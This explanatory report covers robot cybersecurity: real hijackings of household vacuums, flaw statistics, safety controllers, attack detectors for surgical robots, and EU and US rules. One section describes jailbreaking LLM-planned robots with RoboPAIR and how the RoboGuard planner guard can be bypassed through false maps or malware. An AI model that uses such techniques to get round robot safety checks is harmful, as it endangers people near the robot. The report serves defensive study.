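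Encryption and strong passwords don't prevent this kind of failure, because the intruder connects over the encrypted link like any other customer and never uses the victim's account. Owners can do little except disconnect the robot. The maker could have found the fault easily by registering two robots to two accounts and trying to control the second robot from the first account. Tokay0 did essentially this with two ordinary vacuums.

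An ownership check keeps customers out of one another's robots, but someone at the maker with the right credentials can still get in. TechSpot raised this concern about smart-home companies in general after the DJI case.

### The Ecovacs hijackings

The best-documented malicious attacks on household robots took place in May 2024. Australia's ABC News reported in October that strangers had taken over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US cities over a few days. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard broken-up noises from his vacuum and saw in the app that somebody was using its camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the vacuum, but it began to move again, and a voice shouted racist abuse from its speaker in front of his family. On the same day, a hijacked vacuum in Los Angeles chased a family's dog while a voice shouted insults. Another attack followed in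 El Paso a few days later.

Ecovacs attributed the attacks to credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites. This would explain the logins, but the camera and remote control also required a four-digit PIN. Researchers had shown in December 2023 that only the phone app checked the PIN, so an attacker could bypass it with modified software. Nobody has publicly established that the hijackers did so. The Bluetooth attack that Giese and Luedtke demonstrated on Ecovacs robots is a less likely explanation, because the hijackers would have had to be near homes in several distant cities within a few days.

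If Ecovacs is right, an ownership check would not have stopped these intruders, because they logged in as the owners and the cloud correctly matched each account with its robot. The intruders frightened and abused people and invaded their privacy. The attackers who actually caused harm may therefore have used a much simpler method than most of those researchers study.

### Has anyone been injured?

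None of these accounts describes a person injured through a deliberately compromised robot, and earlier sections contain no confirmed case either. The closest event is Hollister's staged encounter with the mower, which left him unhurt. Cynerio found no attacks on the hospital robots, and Modern Robotics & A.I. knew of no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw.

This finding covers only disclosed flaws and press reports. To conclude that no such attack has ever happened, somebody would have to search court files, police reports and injury records in many countries.

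Some coverage of these flaws is misleading. Aviatrix, a security company, writes of the Yarbo flaws that "an attacker exploited" the built-in login, but the passage analyses a possible attack path and names no real incident. ZeroPath writes that Makris showed that hijacking a mower translates directly into physical harm, although nobody was harmed. TechRadar put "targeted by malware" in its headline about the Universal Robots flaw, but the article reported no known exploitation. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) says Makris was run over by his own mower, but Hollister's first-person account makes clear that it was the reporter who was run over. Counting incidents from headlines would probably overstate the number of attacks.

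### Searching the internet for robots

In 2017, *Rogue Robots*, a study by a team in Milan, used search engines that list internet-connected devices to look for industrial robots that anyone online could connect to directly. It found only 28, but it also found 83,673 industrial routers, which manufacturers use for remote maintenance, and 5,105 of these required no login.

The 28 robots were certainly exposed, but the search could find only machines whose replies identified them. The routers were far more numerous, and an attacker could reach a robot through one, but most of them probably served other equipment, such as pumps or packaging machines. About 6% of the routers were open to anyone, and nobody knows how many of those were connected to a robot.

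A year later, DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues at Brown University published *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018). ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2, does not check who is connecting. The team scanned the internet's main address range and found more than 100 machines running it, some of them simulations and others apparently real robots. With the consent of a research group at another US university, they viewed one robot's camera feed and moved the robot. Most of the exposed systems were probably research machines, since laboratories were the main users of ROS.

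More recent figures cover industrial equipment in general. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) summarises a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In it, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as a way in for attackers, up from 33% in 2025, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices. The figures are self-reported and don't single out robots, so they describe the conditions around factory robots more than the danger to any particular robot.

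These methods would all have missed the large consumer fleets. A Romo or Shark vacuum connects outwards to its maker's cloud, so a scan of its home internet address finds nothing, even if that cloud is badly set up. A low number of exposed robots in a scan is therefore little evidence that cloud-connected robots are secure.

### Counting flaws

Flaw databases cover flaws in the cloud and in the robot's own software. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) argued that general databases held too little information about robots and gave a skewed picture of them, so Alias Robotics launched a database for robots that year. The company's announcement, *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, gave makers 90 days to act before a flaw was published.

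On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a broader database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
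| All records: an attacker must touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robots only: exploitable over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots only: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots only: possibly serious physical effects, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The first two rows include AI software and drones, so they are weak evidence about robots in particular. They also don't account for 229 records, which are probably flaws that require an attacker to already have some access to the computer, a separate category in CVSS.

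In CVSS, "network" describes how the flawed software receives data, so a robot behind a firewall can get the same rating as one exposed to the internet. The Universal Robots flaw scored 9.8 on this basis, although the company expects its arms to be unreachable from the internet. The 167 records are therefore not necessarily flaws that anyone on the internet can exploit. The count does show that in about two-thirds of the records, nothing in the robot itself would stop an attacker who could reach it.

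The share of flaws that makers have fixed may be higher than the share with a confirmed fix, because a robot maker can change its cloud software without leaving a public trace. The confirmed share was 90% for AI software, much of which is public code where anyone can see a repair. Still, some of the 128 flaws without a confirmed fix remain open. Spain's INCIBE reported no solution for the three flaws in the Vision 60 patrol robot, one of which let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without a login.

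The group itself rated the 81 records as physically serious, and it stresses that they are not proven attacks. Such ratings depend on assumptions about what a given robot could do to a person, and the comparison of CVSS with RVSS showed how much those assumptions can change a score. According to the group's profile on CTFtime, a site for hacking competitions, its organisers are researchers from VicOne, which sells security for robots and cars. This commercial connection is another reason to seek a second opinion on the 81 records.

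A record also describes one flaw, no matter how many robots it affects, so a flaw in a discontinued toy and Yarbo's shared password could each count once.

### What stays out of the records

Popular consumer robots are likely to be over-represented among reported flaws because researchers examine what they can afford. Azdoufal had bought a vacuum for his home and tokay0 bought two, which cost far less than an industrial arm. AI tools will probably increase the number of disclosures, as Azdoufal's case suggests, even if robots become no less secure. VicOne counts more than 20 public incidents and disclosures in 18 months, but a total that combines the two can't show whether attacks are becoming more common.

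Victims may not know they have been attacked. Swenson found out because the intruder made noise. One who only watched through the camera might have gone unnoticed for months. Factories have a similar problem, since only 18% of the SANS respondents were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack. Strange behaviour is not a reliable sign of an attack either. Activant's *How to break a robot* (2026) recounts how a fleet of empty Waymo taxis converged on a neighbourhood in Atlanta, although nobody had programmed them to.

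The makers are in the best position to know about malicious use, because their servers may hold records of who sent which command to which robot. But they also have the most to lose by looking for it. DJI described its flaw as fixed while thousands of vacuums were still exposed, Yarbo first defended its remote access as a service to customers, and Pudu acted only when its clients found out. A maker that discovered an earlier intruder in its logs might well prefer to fix the flaw quietly, so the few known cases of malicious use are probably an undercount, and nobody outside these companies can estimate by how much.

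## Tests of protective measures

Makers and owners can limit what a hijacked robot does without knowing how often hijackings happen. Their measures differ mainly in how an attacker could undo them. An attacker cannot remove a physical limit, such as a weak motor, over the internet, but one careless server setting can disable the access checks of a whole fleet. Most published tests cover measures that depend on software, so there is less evidence about physical limits, which should be the hardest to defeat.

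### Limits built into the machine

Slow gearing limits the energy of a collision no matter what commands an intruder sends. Low mass, weak motors and the lack of a blade also limit the harm. If a vacuum cleaner weighs 4 kilograms and its motors can't drive it faster than 0.3 metres per second, it would carry at most 0.18 joules into a collision, 1/500 of the 90 joules that the hospital delivery robot reaches without its software limit.

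The closest thing to a test of such limits is the 2009 study in which researchers controlled a toy humanoid that couldn't open a door or light a match. Its maker had not intended this weakness as protection, but it limited the researchers even though they could command every joint. They could still make the toy hold up a set of keys in front of another robot's camera. Weak motors do little to protect information. For that, an owner needs a shutter over the lens or a switch that cuts the microphone's power.

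These limits make robots less useful. A mower has to cut, and an arm that loads 10-kilogram boxes needs motors that can lift them. Leaving off the blade also gives less protection if the robot has a gripper, because it can pick up a kitchen knife. Even the light vacuum cleaner could trip someone if an intruder parked it at the top of a staircase.

### Safety functions on separate hardware

Emergency stops and power and force limiting need electronics, but not necessarily the robot's main computer. The same is true of speed and separation monitoring, which uses scanners or cameras to stop the robot before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066 sets the distance at which the robot must start to stop:

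Distance = walking speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's travel while reacting + robot's travel while braking + a margin for errors

Designers assume a person walks at 1.6 metres per second if the system doesn't measure the speed. If an arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3, the person can walk 0.64 metres before it stops. The arm travels 0.10 metres before it starts braking and 0.15 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.20 metres, the required distance between the person and the arm is 1.09 metres.

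If an intruder doubles the arm's speed and leaves the scanner alone, the arm needs 0.6 seconds and 0.6 metres to stop with the same brakes, and the required separation distance grows to 2.12 metres. The scanner still triggers at 1.09 metres. A person walking towards the arm would meet it about a third of a second later, while it was still moving at roughly 1.2 metres per second. The separation distance protects people only if the speed limit holds too. A safety controller that measures the speed itself and cuts the power can enforce the speed limit, but a line of code in the main program can't.

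Safety hardware can be separate from a robot's main computer and still depend on it, as in the Raven II surgical robot. *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the robot's safety chain. The robot has a physical emergency stop and brakes that clamp the joints when they lose power. A separate safety controller operates the brakes and monitors a regular "I'm alive" signal from the main computer. The main computer checks each motor command against fixed limits. If a command exceeds them, the computer stops the signal, and the safety controller then halts the robot.

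The weakness is that the main computer itself checks the commands. If malware there changes a command after the check, the signal continues and the safety controller does not act. The brakes still gave some protection. They hold the joints whenever the surgeon's foot is off the pedal, so the team's malware had to wait until the pedal was down. But the pedal's status also reaches the robot over the network and through the main computer, so an intruder there might be able to forge it.

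The 2017 attack on Universal Robots' arms succeeded because an intruder could rewrite the limits on force and speed over the network. A manufacturer could require someone to turn a key on the control cabinet before the arm accepts new limits. An attacker would then need someone on site to turn the key, or would have to wait for a technician to turn it for a legitimate change.

A safety controller is harder to keep independent in a humanoid. Cutting the power can make a balancing robot fall, and *Not an Accident* adds that moving it to a fixed recovery pose can also cause a fall or a collision. The paper calls for a stop that adapts to the robot's posture and surroundings. Such a stop depends on data about how the robot is standing, so the maker would have to give an independent safety controller its own sensors and balance program.

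### Triton and the safety controllers of a plant

The best-known attack on a safety system, which involved no robot, took place in 2017, when intruders used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

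A plant's safety controller monitors the process for dangerous conditions and shuts the plant down when it detects them, but does not run the process itself. It has several main processors and tests itself constantly, so that a fault leads to a predictable shutdown. Robot makers look for the same qualities in a safety controller, and these qualities address parts that fail by chance.

The intruders moved from the plant's office network to its control network and from there to the safety system. Triton then changed the program running in the controllers' memory, which let the intruders control them remotely. In August several controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down, and an investigation uncovered the malware. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in Triton. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the controllers reacted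 to a mismatch in the program code of redundant units. Redundancy meant to catch random faults therefore exposed the attack, but only because the attackers had made a mistake.

The malware alone would not have caused an explosion. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's response team for industrial control systems, explains that a disabled safety system does no harm while the process behaves correctly, but becomes dangerous when an attacker also disturbs the process. An attacker who hijacked a robot could do both more easily, because a single cable often connects the computer that moves the arm to the safety controller.

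The controllers that Triton infected accepted new programs only when a physical key was in the "program" position. Somebody had presumably left the key there, since the attackers were able to load the malware. ICS-CERT recommends turning the key only when necessary but concedes that plants have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often. Once installed, Triton accepted its operators' commands in every key position. A key on a robot's cabinet could likewise prevent tampering, but it couldn't remove what an intruder had installed while it was in the "program" position.

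The FBI recommends an isolated network for safety systems, regular audits of the keys, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. Where other systems need data from the safety controller, it advises a one-way gateway that only lets data out. Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, released a corrected controller version in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that plants still used older, vulnerable versions. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that the same attackers had broken into another facility.

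### Catching altered commands

If an intruder gets past the checks on the main computer, a detector may still catch commands that make no physical sense. Alemzadeh and colleagues built one for the Raven II. In the 2015 experiments described in *To Make a Robot Secure*, the robot's own software had detected changes to the contents of commands on the network and stopped the robot. Alemzadeh's team therefore assumed an attacker with malware on the control computer. The malware changed either the surgeon's instructions after they arrived or the motor commands after the software had checked them. On the real robot, changing the motor commands made the arms jump and in a few cases broke their cables.

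The detector uses a mathematical model of the robot's motors and of the three joints that do most to position the instrument. Before a command reaches the motors, the model calculates where the command would move the arm in the next millisecond. Surgeons had advised the team that a jump of more than 1 millimetre within one or two milliseconds is unsafe. The team used 600 runs without tampering to establish what normal movement looks like. To reduce false alarms, the detector raises an alert only if the motor's speed, its acceleration and the joint's speed are all abnormal. One prediction takes 0.011 milliseconds, well within the robot's one-millisecond control cycle.

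The team compared the detector with the robot's built-in checks in 1,925 simulated runs of the first scenario and 1,361 of the second.

| What the malware changed | Method | Harmful cases caught | False alarms in harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's instructions | Dynamics model | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| The surgeon's instructions | Robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Motor commands | Dynamics model | 99.8% | 11.8% |
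| Motor commands | Robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

The model caught more of the harmful cases than the robot's built-in checks, and caught them earlier, because these checks reacted only once the arm had moved wrongly. In the first scenario, however, the model missed 13 harmful cases that the built-in checks caught, so a maker should keep both.

False alarms are the detector's main weakness. The published rates imply that about 380 runs in the first scenario were harmful, so more than a third of the model's alarms there were false. In a hospital, where attacks are rare, nearly all alarms would be false. If ordinary operations set off the detector as often as the harmless runs did, about one operation in eight would have a false alarm. The true rate may be lower, because the harmless runs probably included tampering too slight to cause a jump. A detector that halts the robot would also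 give an attacker another way to interrupt surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest holding the arm in its last safe position instead.

If the detector ran on the main computer, malware there could change a command after the detector had approved it. The team therefore recommends placing the detector as close to the motors as possible. The small processor on the Raven's motor interface is probably too weak for the detector's calculations, so the team proposes a separate trusted module, which it did not build.

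The model also checks only the outgoing commands, so an attacker who falsifies the position readings that come back from the arm could mislead it. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*. They added simulated tampering to recordings from a real Raven II and measured the smallest error that a learned detector could pick out. They used 1 millimetre at the instrument's tip as the largest acceptable error.

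A sudden false jump in a reading was detectable at 0.14 millimetres or more, while an error that built up gradually over about a quarter of a second had to reach 1.3 millimetres. An error counted as detectable if the detector rated a tampered stretch of data as more suspicious than a clean one at least 90% of the time. This is an easier test than raising alarms in an operating theatre, because the detector checks about 15,850 stretches an hour, and an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about 16 false alarms an hour. When the team capped the number of false alarms, it found no usable threshold for any of the three kinds of tampering it had tried.

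Drift over hours is harder still to detect, because the robot's cables also stretch in normal use. Zhang and colleagues found slow tampering of 0.65 millimetres by comparing the reported position with readings from an additional sensor and from two motors that share a cable. An attacker who knows to within 10% how these signals relate can falsify both consistently, and the public recordings are enough to make that estimate. A surgeon watching the screen could see many such errors, but an autonomous surgical robot would correct its movements according to the false readings with nobody there to notice them.

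### Checks on AI planners

A dynamics model can't detect a harmful task made up of normal movements. For robots with an AI planner, researchers have tried to check the plan itself. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built RoboGuard to do this and described it in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. Several of them had also worked on RoboPAIR, the program that finds jailbreaks for robots.

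RoboGuard uses a second language model that never sees the user's request. It receives a description of the robot, the robot's current map of rooms, objects and people, and a few general rules to respect privacy, hurt nobody and avoid hazardous areas. The model uses these to write specific prohibitions in a formal logic, such as "never go to region 4", where a person is standing. An ordinary program then checks the planner's proposed plan against the prohibitions and replaces it with a safe plan if it breaks one.

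Because of the separation, an attacker's persuasive text reaches only the planner. Ravichandran and colleagues also proved that the final plan always obeys the written prohibitions, but not that the second model writes the right ones.

The team tested RoboGuard in three kinds of simulated environments with 70 harmful requests, consisting of ten wordings of each of seven tasks. It then repeated part of the test on a real Jackal robot with 35 harmful requests.

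| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, simulation | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak text, simulation | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without access to the guard, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted with a full view of the guard, simulation | Not applicable | 5.2% |
| RoboPAIR, real robot | 100% | 0% |

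These are large effects, and the tests against attackers who adapt make them more credible than most results for defences. The 0% on the real robot is uncertain, because with no successes in 35 independent attempts, the true rate could still be about 10%. RoboGuard also let the robot carry out all ten harmless tasks tested, but ten is only a small sample. A guard that wrongly blocked a quarter of harmless tasks would still allow ten in a row about once in 18 tries.

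If a guard fails 5% of the time, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because the guard fails mainly in particular situations, such as tests in which it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the team switched off the second model's step-by-step reasoning, the share of attacks that succeeded in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The tests used GPT-4o, so a newer model might do better, but attackers could also use newer models.

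RoboGuard depends on an accurate map. In one demonstration, the planner was instructed to make the robot collide with a person who was not yet on the map. The guard let the robot explore and blocked its approach only after the mapping system had found a person. If an attacker hides the person from the robot's sensors, the guard will not block the collision. Malware between the planner and the motors would bypass the guard.

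Newer monitors work closer to the movement. The 2026 defence described earlier checks whether a vision-language-action model's camera view agrees with the arm's own position readings. It restored most of the arm's success under attack, but the test measured completed tasks, not how many dangerous movements the defence prevented. *Not an Accident* found in October 2026 that attackers can exploit the collision filters of humanoid robots, so makers need to test these filters against hostile use as well as accidents.

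Makers can run some of these tests in simulation before selling a robot. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) describes a tool that applies prepared attacks to a developer's own robot model and shows whether the robot leaves its task or its permitted area. The tool covers only the attacks that VicOne has prepared, and the company sells a fuller version. Feng and colleagues suggest measurements such as how quickly a hardware interlock responds and how often a robot recovers after testers inject a fault, which would make protective measures easier to compare.

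### Control over who gets in

Access measures come last because they consist almost entirely of software. They are also the only measures covered here that can stop an attack before the robot does anything.

The maker of a robot can sign each update with a secret key, so that the robot accepts only programs with a valid signature. The robot holds a public key that can check signatures but can't create them, so an attacker who takes a robot apart still can't forge one. The protection depends on keeping the secret key safe. ICS-CERT judged signing a stop-gap at best against Triton, because the signing credentials were on the same workstation that the attackers would use. A robot must also refuse old versions, or an intruder could install a properly signed program with a known flaw. VicOne's contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2026 gave slight evidence that firmware protection works.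 Sixteen teams solved all but one of the core challenges, and the unsolved one involved cryptography and firmware.

A separate key for each robot keeps one stolen key from exposing the whole fleet. If the cloud gives out the keys, as Unitree's did for the G1 humanoid, it must also check that the customer owns the robot. Adding this check reportedly stopped the demonstrated attack in which one G1 took over another, which is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of the measure. DJI's first fix left thousands of vacuums exposed, which shows why a maker should have someone repeat the attack after every fix.

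Ecovacs blamed stolen passwords for the hijackings of its vacuums. A second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, would help against this kind of attack. The server has to check that code, unlike the Ecovacs PIN, which only the app checked.

Putting a robot on a separate network limits which other devices an intruder can reach from it, but doesn't block commands sent through the maker's cloud, as the case of the Yarbo owner's guest network showed. A one-way gateway would block those commands, but it would also block the owner's app, so it suits a safety controller, which only has to report its state, better than a whole robot. Network barriers also don't stop someone in the next room from attacking the robot over Bluetooth.

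Inside the robot, the open message system of ROS 2 is usually secured with SROS2, a set of tools that gives each program a certificate and a list of the messages it may send and read, and encrypts the traffic. This prevents an outsider with a laptop on the same network from posing as the robot's planner.

The tools are optional, and somebody has to maintain the lists as the software changes. The certificates and their keys are files on the robot, so an intruder with root access can copy them. A compromised program also keeps its permissions, and its false messages look genuine. The tools themselves can contain malicious code. Gong and colleagues cite work on a trojanised SROS2 package, a copy with malicious code hidden inside, as an example of an attack through the software supply chain. Installing the package would compromise the robot.

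### What a slow, gentle robot can still do

Safety functions limit how a robot moves but cannot detect what the movement is for. Even if the hardware reliably prevents an intruder from making the robot move fast or push hard, the intruder can still use it to film a bedroom, lock a door, deliver the wrong medicine or hold a knife.

A limit on a robot's speed and force would not prevent most of the seven harmful tasks in the RoboGuard tests. The tasks were finding the worst place for a bomb, blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon, pushing a shelf onto someone, entering a forbidden area, secretly watching a person and colliding with one. The limit helps against the collision and may leave the robot too weak to topple the shelf. A separate limit on position could keep the robot out of the forbidden area. The other four tasks need neither speed nor strength. Ravichandran and colleagues chose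 the tasks to cover a range of abuses, so the count does not show how often each would occur, but it does undermine any claim that a force-limited robot is safe under a stranger's control.

Limits on force and speed still prevent many of the worst outcomes. In most of the deaths in the US workplace study, a moving robot struck or touched the victim. Robots that met the contact limits for collaborative robots would probably have killed few of these people, but many of the machines couldn't have done their jobs within those limits. The limits work the same way whether a fault or an intruder causes the dangerous movement, provided the intruder can't change them.

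A slow robot also gives people time to react. At 0.25 metres per second it takes four seconds to cover a metre, long enough for most people to step aside or press a stop button. If it is light and its wheels turn freely without power, a nurse can push it away from the emergency exit. Several of the slow harms also require someone to supply the bomb, leave the knife within reach or fail to notice that the medicine is wrong. Spying is the main exception, since it needs only the robot's own camera.

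Checks on the planner directly examine what the robot is being used for, but a cleverly worded instruction or a false map can sometimes defeat them. Neither can make a gearbox turn faster than its mechanical limit. It therefore makes sense to use hardware limits to prevent injuries from blows and crushing, and planner and access checks for other risks. This division works least well for people who can't move away, such as a patient in bed or a small child. Four seconds' warning does little to help them, and limiting the arm's reach and keeping sharp or hot objects out of its gripper protects them better.

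## Standards and laws

Most buyers can't tell whether a robot has a separate safety controller or its own login key, so makers have little commercial reason to pay for either unless a rule requires it. Standards are voluntary, but customers write them into contracts, and EU law presumes that a machine built to a recognised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Laws apply to everyone who sells in a market. Both standards and laws have changed quickly since 2025.

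### What ISO 10218 asks of robot makers

The third edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part for robot makers, limits these requirements to matters that affect the robot's safety. One clause covers design and another covers the instruction handbook. The part for companies that install robots also has a cybersecurity clause, according to IDEC, a supplier of industrial controls.

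ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* explains that makers must now carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment. For guidance, the standard refers to the specification IEC TS 63074, which relies on the IEC 62443 series. An engineer from the chip maker Analog Devices, who sat on the committee, says in the article that they would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443, and that experts still disagree about whether a safety standard should cover cybersecurity at all. The committee is writing further guidance, ISO 20218-3.

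The manufacturer must consider attacks in a risk assessment but decides much of the response itself. The same edition is far more precise about random faults. The 2011 edition required redundancy in safety functions by default. After years of debate, the committee dropped that requirement and set a maximum rate of 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours, or about one in 258 years of continuous operation. No comparable limit exists for attacks. Dropping redundancy probably reduces security only slightly, because the same hostile command would work on both channels, although redundancy reportedly exposed the Triton malware.

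### IEC 62443 and its safety offshoot

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It defines four security levels by the attacker a system should withstand, from someone who breaks a rule by accident to a skilled group with extensive resources. These levels describe deliberate attacks better than a failure rate does, but a manufacturer still has to guess who might attack.

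The series sorts its requirements into seven groups:

- identifying and authenticating whoever connects;
- controlling what each user may do;
- protecting the system's integrity;
- keeping data confidential;
- restricting where data can flow;
- responding to events in time;
- keeping resources available.

Several failures in consumer robots fit these groups, including Yarbo's shared login in the first and DJI's missing ownership check in the second. But IEC 62443 is written for industry, and makers of robot vacuums have no obligation to follow it.

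IEC TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (2023), identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter when an attack could prevent a machine from operating safely. It covers remote access, wireless links, portable devices and attacks through a direct physical connection, such as the one by the contractor with a laptop in the Milan study.

The document leaves out security problems that don't affect safety, such as spying and the Milan team's 2-millimetre error, which could ruin products without endangering the operator. It also excludes deliberate rewiring and physical bypasses of a safety system. For attacks on production, IEC refers makers back to the wider series.

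### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It also takes effect in Northern Ireland, on the same date according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Two of its requirements deal directly with attacks.

Under requirement 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", connecting another device, including a remote one, to a machine must not create a hazard. Makers must adequately protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also record evidence of any intervention in that software. Under requirement 1.2.1, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazard. This requirement also calls for a log, kept for five years, of interventions and of new versions of the safety software.

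Some requirements written to prevent accidents would also hinder an intruder. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), an emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. A machine must still be able to stop if it loses its network connection. Whoever starts a machine must be able to make sure that nobody is in danger, or the machine must detect people or warn them first. But the regulation requires an "appropriate operation" to release the emergency stop and does not specify that a person must do this at the machine, so it may not rule out a remote release.

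In January 2026, five industry federations, including CEMA for farm machinery and EGMF for garden machinery, asked the European Commission to postpone requirement 1.1.9 and the logging duty. CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) proposes 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. The federations estimated that compliance would cost over €1 million for each machine platform. Their listed items add up to €1.33 million, including €1.2 million to pay six people for two years. Companies would have to do much of that work for the Cyber Resilience Act anyway, so the figure is a poor measure of the extra cost of having two dates. The federations' complaint about timing is stronger, because they did not expect the standards that explain the requirements until late 2026.

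The Commission doesn't appear to have granted the request. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the start date and mentioned no exception for cybersecurity. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* also says the date has not moved.

An amending regulation of July 2026, part of the EU's "digital omnibus", removes machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, these concern AI that performs a safety function, such as a vision system that detects people. They could eventually oblige makers to defend such a system against printed patterns that hide a person. It is less clear that they would cover a language model that only plans chores, unless the maker relies on the model's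 refusals to keep people safe.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all products with software that connect to a device or network, whether or not they affect physical safety. It therefore covers cameras and microphones, which the Machinery Regulation mostly does not. It also treats the maker's cloud service as part of the product if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. This matters for robots because the worst fleet flaws were on the makers' servers. The Act excludes medical devices and road vehicles, which have their own rules.

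Makers will have to design products so that only authorised people can gain access, deliver them without known exploitable flaws and set them up securely by default. They must also protect commands, programs and settings against tampering. They have to provide security updates for as long as people can expect to use the product, normally at least five years, and publish a contact point for reports of flaws. Hypershell replied that it was not pursuing such reports, which would breach this last duty. CEMA's letter says that each digital component needs a list of its software, and that one machine often contains more than 100 such components. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main requirements.

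These duties apply to products that makers put on the market from 11 December 2027, and to older ones only after a substantial change. The reporting duty started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and covers robots already sold. A maker that learns of an attacker exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

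This could start to fill the gap in the records of malicious use, but the duty begins only when the maker becomes aware of the attack, so a company that never examines its server logs may have nothing to report. The duty also doesn't cover flaws that researchers found and nobody exploited, so the DJI and Shark flaws would probably not have counted.

### The US listing of foreign robots

The United States has taken a different approach, based on where a robot is made. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC can't authorise equipment on its Covered List, a register of products that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list. The law requires it to list whatever these agencies determine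 to be such a risk.

National Law Review sets out the definition. A covered device moves over the ground and works at a distance from a human operator. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock. It also has all of the following:

- a sensor that perceives its surroundings;
- a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second;
- software, on board or remote, that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote operation.

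The listing includes humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse robots, and household vacuums and mowers. It excludes stationary industrial arms, road and rail vehicles, aerial drones, underwater vehicles, and regulated medical devices such as surgical robots.

Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as foreign-produced, and is therefore listed, unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and US-made parts account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. A robot assembled in Ohio from $1,000 of parts would count as foreign with $600 of US parts and as domestic with $700, even if both versions ran the same software and sent data to the same server abroad. The threshold rises in 2029, to 75% according to Sidley. National Law Review gives 70%, but Sidley cites the procurement rule itself.

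The listing affects only new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), owners can keep their robots, and shops can keep importing and selling models the agency authorised earlier. The listing also does not affect federal government purchases.

The FCC's rules normally bar makers from changing a listed device, which would have blocked security patches for robots already in homes. On the day it listed the robots, the agency waived this rule until at least 1 January 2029 for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. It had learned from its earlier listings of drones and routers, where the waivers came later. Tom's Hardware reports concern that strict enforcement could have left millions of those devices vulnerable. Hardware changes to a robot still need a separate waiver. The FCC granted the first one in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup*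 (2026).

Until 1 January 2028, a maker can also apply to the Department of War for conditional approval. Applicants describe their ownership and supply chain, including where they designed the robot and its software, and submit a plan to move production to the United States. The plan must state how many people they will hire, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest. National Law Review describes this process as closer to a manufacturing commitment than to a technical security audit.

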